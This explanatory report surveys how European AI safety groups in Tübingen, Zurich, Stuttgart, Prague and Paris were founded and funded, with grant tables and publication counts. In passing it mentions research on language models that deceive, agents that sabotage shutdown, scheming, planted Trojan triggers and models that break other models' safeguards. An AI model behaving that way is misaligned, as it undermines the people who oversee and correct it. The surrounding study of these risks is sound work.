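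Industry was also involved from the start. Research.fi's *European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI* lists the car-parts supplier Valeo and the chipmaker Nvidia among the participants. Theobald names self-driving cars and healthcare as areas where failures would do the most damage. The launch statement does not discuss systems that resist correction or copy themselves, although human oversight sounds close to the loss-of-control tradition. Its example of a dangerous AI resembles the Tübingen car detector much more than the delusion box.

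The members originally had funding for three years. The Commission extended it by one year, to the end of August 2026, according to CVC's *European Research Network of Excellence “ELSA” Extended until August 2026* (2025). Angelov reported that by April 2026 ELSA had produced more than 200 publications and attracted more than 300 applications for doctoral study on its topics. The number of applications does not show how many students received places, and members might have written some of the papers without the network.

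### Stuttgart starts from ethics

Hagendorff's group in Stuttgart began in an institute, like those in Tübingen and Zurich, but Hagendorff came from neither machine learning nor security. Its host, the Interchange Forum for Reflecting on Intelligent Systems (IRIS), dates from 2021. According to Cyber Valley's *2021* (2026), IRIS aims to bring researchers together to think critically about how intelligent systems work and how they affect society. The group started in January 2023 with money from the state of Baden-Württemberg, in a programme on "Diversity, Demography, and Democracy".

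Science Media Center Germany's *Dr. Thilo Hagendorff* lists the group as "Ethik generativer KI-Systeme" (ethics of generative AI systems), but the university now calls it "AI Safety". The publication list in University of Stuttgart's *Thilo Hagendorff* shows a similar shift. Hagendorff published an evaluation of ethics guidelines in 2020 and a paper on the blind spots of AI ethics in 2022. A 2024 paper reported that large language models had acquired the ability to deceive, and in 2026 he and his colleagues were studying whether groups of AI agents sabotage attempts to shut them down.

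Two American funders, Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, now pay for part of this work. The University of Stuttgart announced the awards in *IRIS3D Group Leader, Dr. Hagendorff, Receives Funding for Research on AI Safety* (2026), about two years after the deception paper. Hagendorff therefore seems to have moved from ethics to safety research before the funders supported him, though they may have influenced what he did next, or what he called it.

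The University of Stuttgart group is small and temporary. Its *2 PhD Positions in AI Safety* advertised two doctoral posts for people who would look for new behaviour in models, especially deception. The university's *AI Safety* page lists the project as running until December 2026. That page describes the group's current aims, including "Research on AI Safety", and is not evidence of its aims in January 2023.

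### Prague offers a home to an existing agenda

ACS, the Prague group, had a research agenda before it announced itself on the forum LessWrong. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the forum, dates the post 4 June 2022. Kulveit and Gavenčiak were the core of the group, and Mihaly Barasz and Gavin Leech were its first collaborators. Kulveit had taken a doctorate in physics at Charles University and then worked on AI alignment and existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, according to MATS's *Jan Kulveit*.

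The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group was hosted by the Center for Theoretical Study, a small institute at Charles University where statistical physicists work alongside anthropologists, ecologists and philosophers. The founders also had a separate nonprofit, so that they could pay competitive salaries and spend money more flexibly than a university can. The group explained that they wanted access to the knowledge in academia, which they thought LessWrong readers undervalued. They also hoped that academic critics would keep their standards up. Young researchers could take a master's degree or doctorate with the group, which let them work on alignment without giving up on an academic career.

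The Prague group's central idea was the "alignment interface", the boundary between two systems with different goals. Such boundaries exist between an AI company and its model, between the company and its government, between two governments, and between two AI systems. Most alignment researchers work on a single boundary and assume that other people, or a well-behaved future AI, will deal with the rest. The group thought it quite likely that the problems at different boundaries strongly affect each other. For example, an AI that understands people well enough to persuade them could serve its makers perfectly and still disrupt politics.

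The founders described three theoretical projects. The first concerned agents made up of other agents, such as companies or political movements. Game theory describes how agents at the same level cooperate or threaten each other, but the founders knew of no equally good theory of how a whole relates to its parts. Social choice theory describes how individual preferences add up to a collective one, but covers little of how the collective changes the individuals. The founders wanted a "vertical game theory" that covered both directions.

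The founders' next project was about what it means to align an AI with a person. They modelled a person as a system of parts that may want different things, with some procedure, such as a vote, to settle what the person does. An alignment method is supposed to produce an AI that serves this person. The target is clear if all the parts agree, but otherwise the AI could serve the current winner of the vote, a compromise, or whatever the parts would agree on after long reflection. Someone who wants to stay up late every evening and regrets it every morning would get a different assistant in each case. The founders also worried that even an AI aligned in this sense might have a reason to push people towards consistency, whether or not that was good for them, because consistent people are easier to serve.

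The last project concerned a hypothetical world of many AI services, none of them strong enough to take over. The founders wanted to know which kinds of system would be favoured by competition, and whether harmful patterns could emerge and act as if they had goals of their own.

A commenter under the post objected to the whole approach, arguing that the boundary between developers and their AI is far harder and more lethal than any other, and that nobody is on course to solve it. The commenter considered the other boundaries a distraction because political problems have little in common with that technical challenge. The commenter is right if the first very powerful system decides everything, because what matters then is whether its makers can control it. But if weaker systems change politics, markets and institutions for years beforehand, the problems will already have affected each other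 by the time that system arrives. The announcement gave examples of how this could happen but did not estimate how strong the effects would be.

The founders named Andrew Critch and David Krueger, Eric Drexler and John Wentworth as the researchers whose thinking was closest to their own. None of them worked at Charles University. The group still suited its host, the Center for Theoretical Study, because Kulveit's background was in complex networks and the institute had long worked on the general theory of complex systems. The institute's *Thursday Seminars*, however, describes a shift towards the Anthropocene, the era in which human activity dominates the planet. Its page on the group, *Natural and artificial intelligence*, names six researchers. The group was one of the institute's many interests and was left to work independently. Any influence Prague had on the agenda probably came through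 Kulveit's physics training there, before he went to Oxford.

The same building has hosted a summer school. According to Privacy Salon's *Human-aligned AI Summer School*, the teaching is mostly technical and focuses more on ways of thinking about alignment than on the latest results. Its intended students include doctoral students and machine-learning researchers outside universities, and it assumes they already know how current systems work. A school like this can reach the neighbouring researchers whom the first AI Safety Camp did not try to persuade.

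### Paris begins with courses

CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, grew out of teaching. Its parent, the French association EffiSciences, had organised AI safety courses and events for about two years and, by its own count, reached more than 1,000 students. Members of the future CeSIA team created ML4Good, a ten-day bootcamp in technical AI safety that others copied in several countries. They also taught accredited courses at two elite French universities, ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay. They described the teaching as the only accredited course in France on the safety of general-purpose AI, and perhaps the first in continental Europe since 2022.

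CeSIA wrote in its launch post that it had created the organisation in March 2024, but on Manifund, a website where projects ask donors for money, it wrote that EffiSciences had established the centre in May. According to the Manifund page, CeSIA was not yet a legal body and its donors had to give to EffiSciences, which probably explains the difference. The team may have started in March and opened under the new name in May, but without a registration record, neither date can be ruled out.

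Most of the founders came from effective altruism or alignment research. Ségerie, the director, had coordinated EffiSciences's work on AI. Florent Berthet, head of operations, had co-founded the French effective-altruism organisation. Alexandre Variengien, head of research, had interned at Redwood Research, an American alignment organisation. Vincent Corruble linked the team to academia as an associate professor at Sorbonne University and a regular visitor to CHAI, an alignment research centre at Berkeley. On its fundraising page, the team planned for the equivalent of six full-time staff. By the time of the launch post, a few months before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, it had eight employees, three freelancers and many volunteers.

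The founders wrote that because they were in France, they would concentrate on what they could achieve in France and Europe. They pointed to the coming summit, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and French enthusiasm for releasing AI models openly, which they thought made misuse harder to control.

Neel Nanda, an alignment researcher, asked on the fundraising page why such a small organisation wanted to do advocacy, research and training at once. Berthet replied that the activities supported each other: the training produced volunteers, and the research was "instrumental to policy outreach", because public institutions were interested in the team's tools. BELLS, the main research project at the time, was a benchmark for the separate systems that watch a language model for dangerous inputs and outputs. It is therefore a rare case in which the founders acknowledged that local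 institutions, through regulation and access to officials, gave them a reason to keep up a technical project.

Berthet conceded that they might have to drop some activities. The teaching, at least, seems to have brought people into the groups that began inside institutes. CeSIA thanked a Jeanne Salle among its collaborators, and *AI Safety and Alignment*, the page of Andriushchenko's group at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, now lists a doctoral student of that name.

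### A network without money, and a launch in Zurich

On 5 April 2023, a year before CeSIA began, several researchers and organisers launched the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS) online. According to ENAIS, they wanted to connect people who worked alone or in small groups, and to help researchers find funding, collaborators and someone who could formally employ them. They limited the network to Europe for practical reasons that had little to do with the choice of research problems. A European network could better address local issues such as the EU's AI Act, its members could work together more smoothly, and free travel within the Schengen area made events easier to organise.

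At first ENAIS had a board of temporary volunteers and no funding for permanent staff. The founders advised anyone interested in a paid position to wait, warning "don't quit your job yet!" *Scaling AI Safety in Europe*, a later LessWrong post, again proposes a distributed approach to coordinating European groups. According to Manifund's *2026 European Frontier AI Safety Day*, an organiser was raising money in 2026 for an in-person meeting of about 230 people, intended partly to build trust between researchers and policymakers.

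EuroSafeAI presented itself at a launch event in Zurich as a research organisation concerned with defending democracy, making many interacting AI systems safe, and preventing misuse. It listed Zhijing Jin, an assistant professor in Toronto, among the speakers. Despite its name, the group may have a strong connection with Canada. Its starting date and size are uncertain.

### Italy, Spain, the north and the east

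Other institutions have formally committed to safety research in the broad sense by joining ELSA. Theobald lists seven research institutions from Italy, more than from any other country. They include the universities of Cagliari, Genoa and Milan. The Nordic founding members were the University of Helsinki and KTH in Stockholm, and the Spanish ones included the Computer Vision Center near Barcelona.

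In June 2025 ELSA began adding fifteen more members. University of Freiburg's *Fifteen research institutions and universities join the renowned Network of Excellence “ELSA”* names ELLIS units in Delft, Warsaw and Alicante among them, along with the Czech Technical University in Prague, which is separate from Kulveit's university. Neither list contains a Bulgarian, Norwegian or Danish institution. ELSA recruited largely through ELLIS, so a group without ties to ELLIS could easily be missing.

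ELLIS membership does not show that an institution has a safety group, but there is more specific evidence for Alicante. Hagendorff spent nearly eight weeks there in spring 2025, according to ELLIS Alicante's *Thilo Hagendorff*, and he published a 2026 paper with Erik Derner and Nuria Oliver of that institute on reasoning models that break other models' safeguards. The visit between ELLIS-connected researchers seems to explain their choice of problem better than anything about Alicante or Stuttgart does.

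### Groups that never announced themselves

A group that never found a host or a first grant would usually have had nothing to announce, so launch notices mostly record successful foundings. The table therefore cannot show how often attempts to start a group succeed, or whether they fail more often in some countries than others. Closures are also easy to miss, because a group can end without an announcement when its leader's fixed-term contract runs out.

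CeSIA's fundraising page is more candid about risks than most, since donors want to know them. The team feared that it would not find enough money or enough people who understood both AI and French politics, that companies and officials would resist, and that its own work might deepen the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety in France. These risks are partly local, and they would apply equally to a group that failed before it became known.

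Local founding records omit some organisations because former students started them elsewhere. Marius Hobbhahn earned two bachelor's degrees, a master's and a doctorate in Tübingen, then started Apollo Research, which studies the risk of scheming by AI systems. Although Apollo would not appear in a Tübingen launch notice, the Tübingen AI Center's *Meet our Alumnus* celebrates him as a former student.

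The notices also seldom mention rejected alternatives. The organisers of the first AI Safety Camp did record that they had considered Berlin before choosing Gran Canaria. But the Prague founders explained why they wanted a university without saying why they chose that one, and ETH Zurich did not name the candidates it turned down. Without a record of the rejected places and people, it is hard to tell whether anyone chose a location for its research environment or took the post that was open.

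## Grant records: who paid for the work

Founders seldom recorded why they picked their research problems, but donors usually state what a grant is for. If one donor funds the same kind of work in Tübingen, Zurich and California, the donor's priorities may explain the choice of problem better than the location does. Continental groups have received fairly small sums specifically for safety research from a few private donors who worry about very capable AI, and far larger sums for AI research in general from governments, the EU and one German foundation.

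### Donors who worry about advanced AI

Open Philanthropy paid for robustness research by Matthias Hein, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge at the University of Tübingen. It files such grants under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" and says that these all support robustness "as a means to improve AI safety", though the researchers may have had other motives. Brendel and Bethge had both worked on the 2019 snow benchmark before these grants.

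Florian Tramèr's group in Zurich received two smaller grants from Open Philanthropy. One helped Tramèr and a doctoral student, Javier Rando Ramirez, run a competition in detecting Trojans, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model so that a chosen input sets off bad behaviour. The other paid for a benchmark that tests whether agents built on language models can invent and carry out attacks that beat defences published in academic papers.

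The largest single grant came from Open Philanthropy under its new name, Coefficient Giving. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Coefficient Giving* announces $1 million for Maksym Andriushchenko's research on autonomous agents and rigorous ways to evaluate models. The donor also pays for training. Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good — AI Safety Bootcamps* records a January 2025 grant to the bootcamps, which began in France, following earlier support in May 2024.

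The Prague group's main recorded donor is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype and gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) describes the fund's unusual way of choosing grantees. Several evaluators estimate how much good each additional dollar would do for each applicant. They discuss and revise their figures while software simulates how each evaluator would distribute the money. Tallinn decides how far to defer to each evaluator and can adjust the final amounts. The procedure favours applicants who excite at least one evaluator over those whom everyone mildly likes.

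The details of the funding changed from year to year. The totals in Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) include money from Lightspeed Grants, a parallel scheme whose largest funder was Tallinn. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) introduces separate panels for "fairness" and "freedom" beside the main one. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists part of the money as matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other people donate too.

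| Recipient | Funder | Amount | Date, where known | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matthias Hein, University of Tübingen | Open Philanthropy | $300,000 over three years | 2021 | Adversarial robustness |
| Wieland Brendel, University of Tübingen | Open Philanthropy | $590,000 over three years | 2021 | Early-career research on robustness |
| Matthias Bethge, University of Tübingen | Open Philanthropy | $575,000 | 2023 | Adversarial robustness |
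| Maksym Andriushchenko, ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Coefficient Giving | $1,000,000 | Late 2025 or after | Safety of autonomous agents, evaluations |
| Florian Tramèr, ETH Zurich | Open Philanthropy | $130,000 | | Benchmark of agents that attack defences |
| ETH Zurich Foundation (USA) | Open Philanthropy | $25,000 | For a 2024 event | Trojan detection competition |
| ACS, Prague | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $425,000 | 2022 | General support |
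| ACS, Prague | Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed | $243,500 | 2023 | General support |
| ACS, Prague | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64,000 | 2024 | General support |
| ACS, Prague | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Up to $706,000 | 2025 | General support |
| EffiSciences, Paris | Lightspeed | $10,000 | 2023 | General support |
| ENAIS | Lightspeed | $55,000 | 2023 | |
| CeSIA, Paris | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $48,000 | 2024 | General support |
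| ML4Good | Open Philanthropy | $140,382 | January 2025 | Bootcamps |

These entries total about $4.3 million. More than half went to Tübingen and a third to the Prague group. Even Andriushchenko's grant is less than half a percent of the $205 million in Coefficient grants that Transformer reported.

The Prague group's figure for 2025 is $706,000, eleven times its figure for 2024. The three evaluators on the freedom panel recommended $689,000 of it. The year before, the panel had at least two of the same members and recommended $12,000 for the group. The increase is partly because the panel had much more to give. Its recommendations across all applicants rose from $3.29 million to $13.99 million.

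Part of the 2025 figure is also uncertain, because $306,000 of it is a matching pledge. The other $400,000 does not depend on outside donations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives 0.5, 1 and 3 as examples of matching rates. To collect the whole pledge, the group would have to raise $612,000 from other donors at a rate of 0.5, or $102,000 at a rate of 3.

Donors known for funding AI safety sometimes fund other work too. Schmidt Sciences pays for some of the safety research in Lausanne, Zurich, Stuttgart and Tübingen. In 2025 it also gave three of its 28 new AI2050 fellowships to researchers at EPFL, more than at any other institution. Each is worth $500,000 over three years. According to EPFL (2025), Antoine Bosselut will use the money to make language models work in more of the world's languages, Charlotte Bunne will model cells and tissues, and Martin Schrimpf will build digital twins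 of the human brain. A list of AI safety funding should leave out these three fellowships, even though together they are worth more than Andriushchenko's grant.

### Institute budgets and European grants

The institutes themselves receive much larger sums. In December 2020 the Hector Foundation, a private foundation, pledged up to €100 million over ten years for research fellowships in Tübingen (ELLIS, 2020). Its founder, Hans-Werner Hector, made his money as a co-founder of the software company SAP and wanted Germany to play an important role in AI research. Cyber Valley's *First ELLIS Institute in Tübingen gets go-ahead* reports another €25 million from the state of Baden-Württemberg, which also agreed to house and administer the institute. The institute therefore had both philanthropic and public backing. It was to offer researchers "the greatest possible freedom". None of its backers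 asked for work on safety in particular, though Schölkopf, its director, hoped for AI "based on our European values".

Other sources give larger totals for the region, but adding them up would count some of the money twice. idw (2024) puts the state's support for Cyber Valley, the AI research campus in Tübingen and Stuttgart, at more than €370 million by June 2024. Max Planck Society's *A boost for artificial intelligence* reports several hundred million euros for AI in Tübingen, including the Hector gift.

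ELSA is the clearest case of public money for safety in the broad sense. Its budget of about €10 million sounds generous until one divides it among 26 members:

€10 million ÷ 26 members ÷ 3 years ≈ €128,000 per member per year

The members did not necessarily receive equal shares, and some of the money went to companies outside the network. CVC reports that ELSA's calls for industry gave twelve start-ups and small firms €60,000 each, or €720,000 in all. Still, the average suggests that ELSA could pay for a post or two and some travel at each member, and that the members paid for most of the research from their own budgets.

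The network has also helped win further grants. ELSA (2026), a presentation, lists several later projects and applications, including ELLIOT, an EU project on general-purpose models that combine text, images and other data. ELLIOT is closer to building AI than to making it safe. The presentation also mentions a study with SaferAI, a French nonprofit, on how AI affects cybersecurity risks. SaferAI is on Tallinn's list too, with up to $311,000 in 2025, so the two sources of funding sometimes overlap in one project.

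The European Research Council (ERC), the EU's funder of individual researchers, rarely uses AI safety terms. One of the hundreds of project titles in its *ERC Starting Grants 2026 List of Principal Investigators* (2026) contains the word "alignment". That project, led by Robert Gorwa at the WZB, a social science centre in Berlin, is about the politics of alignment, not how to achieve it. Michael Hahn at Saarland University will work on reliable reasoning in language models, and Lars Lindemann at ETH Zurich will work on robustness in groups of autonomous machines. Both projects would probably count as safety research under a broad definition, though neither title contains the word "safety". The list does not give grant amounts.

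### Swiss access to EU money

When ELSA began in 2022, Switzerland had no access to much of Horizon Europe, the EU research programme that funds it. According to Theobald, the EU provided about €7.5 million of ELSA's budget, and the United Kingdom and Switzerland provided the other €2.5 million. This let ETH Zurich and EPFL join the network and work on the same three programmes as the German groups. By 2026, the Swiss groups could also win some EU grants. The European Research Council lists 36 researchers with Swiss hosts among that year's winners, including six at ETH Zurich and four at EPFL.

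The grants in the table are hard to reconcile with the idea that exclusion from EU programmes pushed Swiss researchers towards American donors, and so towards those donors' favourite problems. Researchers in Tübingen, who had full access to EU programmes, received almost $2.5 million from Open Philanthropy and its successor, about sixteen times the $155,000 granted to ETH. Grants to named institutions are an incomplete measure, but if a lack of EU money had driven Swiss groups to these donors, we would expect ETH to have received more than Tübingen.

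### One grant and its host

How much does a safety grant matter to a group whose host already pays for research? Andriushchenko's group at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen is a good case, because both figures are available. The group's one earmarked safety grant of known size is Coefficient's $1 million. The host's basic funding is the Hector Foundation's €100 million and the state's €25 million. For a rough comparison, a dollar can stand for a euro:

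1 million ÷ 125 million = 0.8%

On this measure the grant is almost nothing. But the basic funding has to last ten years (assuming the state's share runs as long as Hector's) and to support as many as 15 research groups. An equal share for one group would be

125 million ÷ 10 years ÷ 15 groups ≈ 830,000 a year

If Coefficient's grant runs for three years, as the grants to Hein and Brendel did, it provides about 330,000 a year, or 40% of the group's share.

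The second comparison is fairer, since Andriushchenko cannot spend the other groups' money. It still depends on guesses about the grant's length and how the institute divides its funds. If there were fewer than 15 groups, each share would be larger and the grant would matter less. Other income would have the opposite effect. Schmidt Sciences' *Maksym Andriushchenko* lists him under the programme "Science of Trustworthy AI" but gives no amount.

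### Did the grants change what people studied?

A grant of this size can have more influence than its share of the budget suggests. Basic funding tends to go on salaries and buildings that a group would need whatever it studied. Group leaders often need a grant to take on another doctoral student or rent computing time. The student will then spend several years on the problem in the grant application, and some of these students will later supervise others.

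The Zurich benchmark is the best evidence that a donor steered research. Tramèr's grant came through a request for proposals in which Open Philanthropy asked for ways to test language-model agents on "consequential real-world tasks", so the donor had settled part of the topic before anyone in Zurich applied. This probably explains why agents carry out the attacks in the project. The focus on attacks seems to have come from Tramèr, who trained in security and whose group already specialised in attacking AI systems.

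The grants to Tübingen are weaker evidence. Hein, Brendel and Bethge were known for robustness, and a donor who wants robustness research will pick people who already do it. The same goes for Andriushchenko, because the purpose of the Coefficient grant closely matches the plans that the Tübingen AI Center published when he was hired. His host promises the greatest possible freedom and would presumably have let him carry out those plans without the grant, if more slowly. Also, if Coefficient pays for a student whom the institute would otherwise have paid for, the institute can spend the money it saves on work unrelated to safety.

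The Hein grant was for work on robustness, and the later Andriushchenko grant was for work on autonomous agents. Language models became much more capable in the years between, and Andriushchenko describes the same change of topic in his own career. The donor and the researcher could both have been responding to the technology, rather than the donor leading researchers from one topic to the other.

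In Prague, by contrast, the grants are for general support, so the group can spend them on any problem it likes. The founders had also worked out their agenda by the time they announced the group in June 2022, about when the first grant arrived. Tallinn's money therefore probably didn't influence their choice of problems, but it could have determined whether the group survived, and so whether anyone at Charles University worked on those problems. A donor who supports only groups it agrees with will steer a field toward its own priorities, even if no researcher changes topic to please anyone.

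Researchers may also choose topics in anticipation of a donor's wishes. Someone who hopes for a grant in two years may start on a suitable problem now, and when the money comes, it will look as if the interest came first. A test would compare the later topics of researchers who narrowly won a grant with those of researchers who narrowly missed one, but neither Open Philanthropy nor Tallinn's fund publishes a list of the applicants it narrowly rejected.

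### €125 million for new AI labs

In July 2026 SPRIND, the German government's agency for breakthrough innovation, chose ten teams to build new AI labs in Europe. The scheme is a contest in three stages, and SPRIND (2026) sets out what each stage is worth:

- ten teams receive up to €3 million each;
- up to six of them go on to receive €8 million more;
- up to three finalists receive a further €15.5 million.

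A team funded at every stage receives €26.5 million. The contest can pay €3 million each to ten teams, then €8 million each to six and €15.5 million each to three, for a total of up to €124.5 million. That is nearly thirty times the total of the safety grants in the table. Even the smallest prize, for work that runs only until February 2027, is up to three times Andriushchenko's grant.

To enter, a team had to promise at least a tenfold improvement in something measurable, such as energy use, data needs, or the ability to keep learning. Safety was not among the examples. Minor improvements to existing designs did not qualify, according to SPRIND's *THE VISION* (2026). One team in SPRIND's *TEN TEAMS SELECTED FOR NEXT FRONTIER AI* (2026) is training a model on the weights of other neural networks, the numbers a network learns in training. SPRIND presents this model as a way to make language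 models more efficient, though in principle it might also help people see what a network has learned.

The comparison is a little unfair to SPRIND. Building an AI lab costs far more than studying a finished model, and the agency's job is to create companies. A government that didn't fund such labs would not necessarily spend the money on alignment instead. Still, the contest's finalists include companies that came out of ETH Zurich and the University of Tübingen, which are also in the table. One such company can receive about twenty times as much in its first seven months or so as Tramèr's two grants combined.

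The contest also shows that public money does not always go to teams in the country that provides it. It is a German federal scheme, but only three of the ten teams are in Germany. Two are in Switzerland and two are in the United Kingdom.

Governments can fund alignment research under that name, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. Total support had reached £27 million by the time the project announced its first 60 grants. The programme is open to researchers worldwide, so British public money could also fund alignment research on the continent.

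### What grant lists leave out

The lists themselves have the same problem on a smaller scale. Tallinn's money for the Prague group goes to Epistea, a Czech nonprofit that also receives money on behalf of other projects. In the 2024 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Epistea was the receiving charity for $774,000, of which $64,000, about 8%, was for the Prague group. The largest part, $505,000, was for the AI Futures Project, an American organisation that forecasts the development of AI. Sorting the grants by the charity's address would therefore credit Prague with about twelve times the amount meant for the research group. It could also lead to the Trojan competition's grant being counted as American, because Open Philanthropy paid the American arm of ETH Zurich's foundation.

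Fellowships are easy to miss because they are awarded to individuals. A search for grants to EPFL may miss both fellowships that Schmidt Sciences lists for Andriushchenko's doctorate there. The acknowledgements in conference papers include some of this support, but they are less likely to include the value of in-kind help, such as free computing time or early access to a company's model. Such help can matter more to a university group than another $25,000.

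Some listed grants may never have been paid, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes recommendations and warns that some may never become grants. Other entries give no amount, including the awards from Coefficient and Schmidt Sciences to Thilo Hagendorff's group in Stuttgart. The lists also go out of date quickly. For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million, with results due over the autumn, and the table includes none of that money.

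## Publication counts: how much research came from where

Publication records capture more research than grant records do, because researchers publish whether or not a donor classes their work as safety research. Germany ranks third in the world in the broadest count of papers from 2019 to 2024, slightly ahead of the United Kingdom. But continental Europe has only a very small share of the people counted at dedicated safety organisations. Most of the difference comes from what each count includes.

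### A classifier and its mistakes

The broadest count comes from ETO, whose classifier sorts a database of more than 280 million scholarly articles, including preprints. According to ETO's *Documentation* of the database, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labeled each one as AI safety or not. Other researchers independently labeled 256 of these, and their labels matched the originals 75% of the time. The staff then wrote 83 rules of thumb, mostly searches for particular words or dates, used them to give rough labels to thousands of articles, and trained the classifier on those labels.

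When the team tested the model against human verdicts, 73.1% of the articles it marked as safety really were (its precision). It found 79.8% of the articles that people had marked as safety (its recall). Together the two figures give a corrected estimate:

estimated safety articles = articles counted × precision ÷ recall

For Germany, correcting the count of 2,588 articles for both kinds of error gives about 2,370. The errors nearly cancel in the total, but about 700 of the 2,588 articles are probably not safety research even by ETO's own definition. The real number of false alarms may be higher, because the staff chose many of the test articles from places where safety work was likely to appear. Where safety work is rarer, more of the articles this kind of model flags are false alarms.

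ETO calls its definition of AI safety research "broad by design". Besides robustness and alignment, it covers bias, explanations of AI decisions, and systems that coordinate with people. It covers less theory, since research agendas do not count and a paper that mainly reframes a problem is less likely to. A carmaker's test of a pedestrian detector would therefore qualify more easily than some of the Prague group's work on agents made up of other agents.

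### Germany and the United Kingdom almost level

This table shows ETO's figures for 2019 to 2024. Top-cited articles are the 10% of each year's safety articles with the most citations, and the last column shows them as a share of each country's total.

| Country | Articles | Growth | Citations per article | Top-cited articles | Top-cited share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 48.1 | 1,643 | 14% |
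| China | 6,772 | 365% | 35.5 | 916 | 14% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 32.3 | 264 | 10% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 37.8 | 313 | 13% |
| France | 1,159 | 109% | 32.0 | 99 or fewer | Under 9% |
| Italy | 1,047 | 176% | 25.5 | 100 | 10% |

France's figure for top-cited articles is an upper limit, because France is outside ETO's top ten on that measure and tenth-placed South Korea has 99. Switzerland is outside the top ten for both total and top-cited articles, so it can have had at most 931 articles, the number for tenth-placed Japan.

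According to ETO's *Documentation* for the published tables, each article counts once for every country where at least one author's organisation is based. A paper by two people in Tübingen and one in London adds one to Germany's count and one to the United Kingdom's. The authors' nationalities and later moves don't affect the count.

Because of this double counting, the country counts can't be added together to get a continental total. The counts for Germany, France and Italy sum to 4,794, but the number of different papers lies somewhere between that and 2,588, which would be the total if every French and Italian article had a German co-author. Double counting does not explain Germany's lead over the United Kingdom, because a joint German and British paper adds one to each country's count.

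Germany's lead over the United Kingdom is only 117 articles, well within the classifier's error. If 71% of the German articles and 75% of the British ones really were safety research, Germany would have about 1,840 and the United Kingdom about 1,850. ETO gives no accuracy figures by country, so a difference in accuracy of this size can't be ruled out.

The order also changed between editions. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covers 2018 to 2023, put the United Kingdom ahead of Germany. The later edition replaced 2018 with 2024, which may have helped Germany because its output grew faster than the United Kingdom's. But ETO had also revised its data on where authors work, as its *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* explains.

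The American figures suggest that such revisions can have a large effect. In ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which covers 2017 to 2022, 40% of articles had an American author. The share was 30% in the next edition and 21% in the latest. The 30% share was roughly 13,500 of about 45,000 articles. The latest American total is lower, at 11,829, even though the newer period replaced an early year with a later one and American output was growing. The drop cannot reflect a real decline in research, so it is safer to compare countries within one edition than to track one country across editions.

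ETO also leaves out any article that has neither an English title nor an English abstract. A German paper with an English abstract still counts. This rule probably excludes few continental European papers in machine learning, where researchers publish mostly in English. It may exclude more in law and ethics, though ETO's definition already leaves out much of that work.

### A university in Munich and a maker of car parts

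The Technical University of Munich is the only continental institution among the ten most productive organisations. It has 340 articles, about 13% of Germany's total and nearly three times Germany's lead over the United Kingdom. These articles average 27.5 citations, the lowest average in the top ten. The groups whose founding records are described above are all based elsewhere.

Robert Bosch, a German engineering company that supplies carmakers, is the only European firm among the ten leading companies, with 93 articles. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* also lists Bosch and BMW among the most prolific companies in research on autonomy, which includes self-driving cars. This is some evidence that local industry influenced what German researchers studied. But Bosch would account for less than 4% of the German total even if all its articles had an author in Germany, and the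 tables do not show how many university papers were about cars.

### Citations and selective conferences favour Britain

By definition, about 10% of the world's safety articles are top-cited, and the share among German articles is almost exactly the same. At the British rate, about 328 German articles would have been top-cited instead of 264.

London's AI companies and their well-known co-authors don't easily explain the gap. Australia is far from every hub, yet 230 of its 1,186 articles (19%) are top-cited, a higher share than in the United States. Citations also depend on a paper's topic and co-authors. An article with one author in Stuttgart and nine at Google counts as fully German, so a country's citation record partly reflects its collaborators.

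The United Kingdom leads Germany in conference papers as well as citations. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts papers on "responsible AI" that six selective conferences accepted. Its definition is also broad, and unlike ETO's it includes privacy. In 2025 the United Kingdom had 103 such papers, Germany 68 and Italy 29. Germany therefore leads the United Kingdom only in the total number of articles. European output at these conferences fell in both 2024 and 2025, but figures for a single year can vary widely. The American count halved from 788 in 2024 to 394 in 2025, while China's rose from 322 to 812.

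Broad counts also combine research communities that have little to do with each other. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model check the matches. Of the 6,442 papers they kept, 45% matched only safety terms, 46% matched only ethics terms, and fewer than 10% matched both. 83% of collaborations were within one community, but about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used terms from both lists, so the communities are less separate than the collaboration figure suggests. Still, a country could rank high in ETO's count through work on fairness while doing little on alignment, and the country totals would not show it.

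### 55,794 papers at three conferences

A narrower count from 2026 covers every paper accepted from 2019 onwards at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, except for NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. A language model read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to one of four classes: AI safety, meaning work on misalignment and the risks of advanced models; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The Tübingen paper on car detectors in the snow would probably fall under reliability.

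Of the 55,794 papers, 2,328 (4.2%) were about safety. The number of safety papers rose 111-fold, from nine in 2019 (0.3% of that year's papers) to 999 in 2026 (8.3%). The conferences also accepted more than four times as many papers in 2026 as in 2019, so the share of safety papers rose about 25-fold.

| Topic | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
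| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising work that people cannot fully check) | 164 | 7% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 | 2% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2% |
| Safety of many interacting agents | 45 | 2% |
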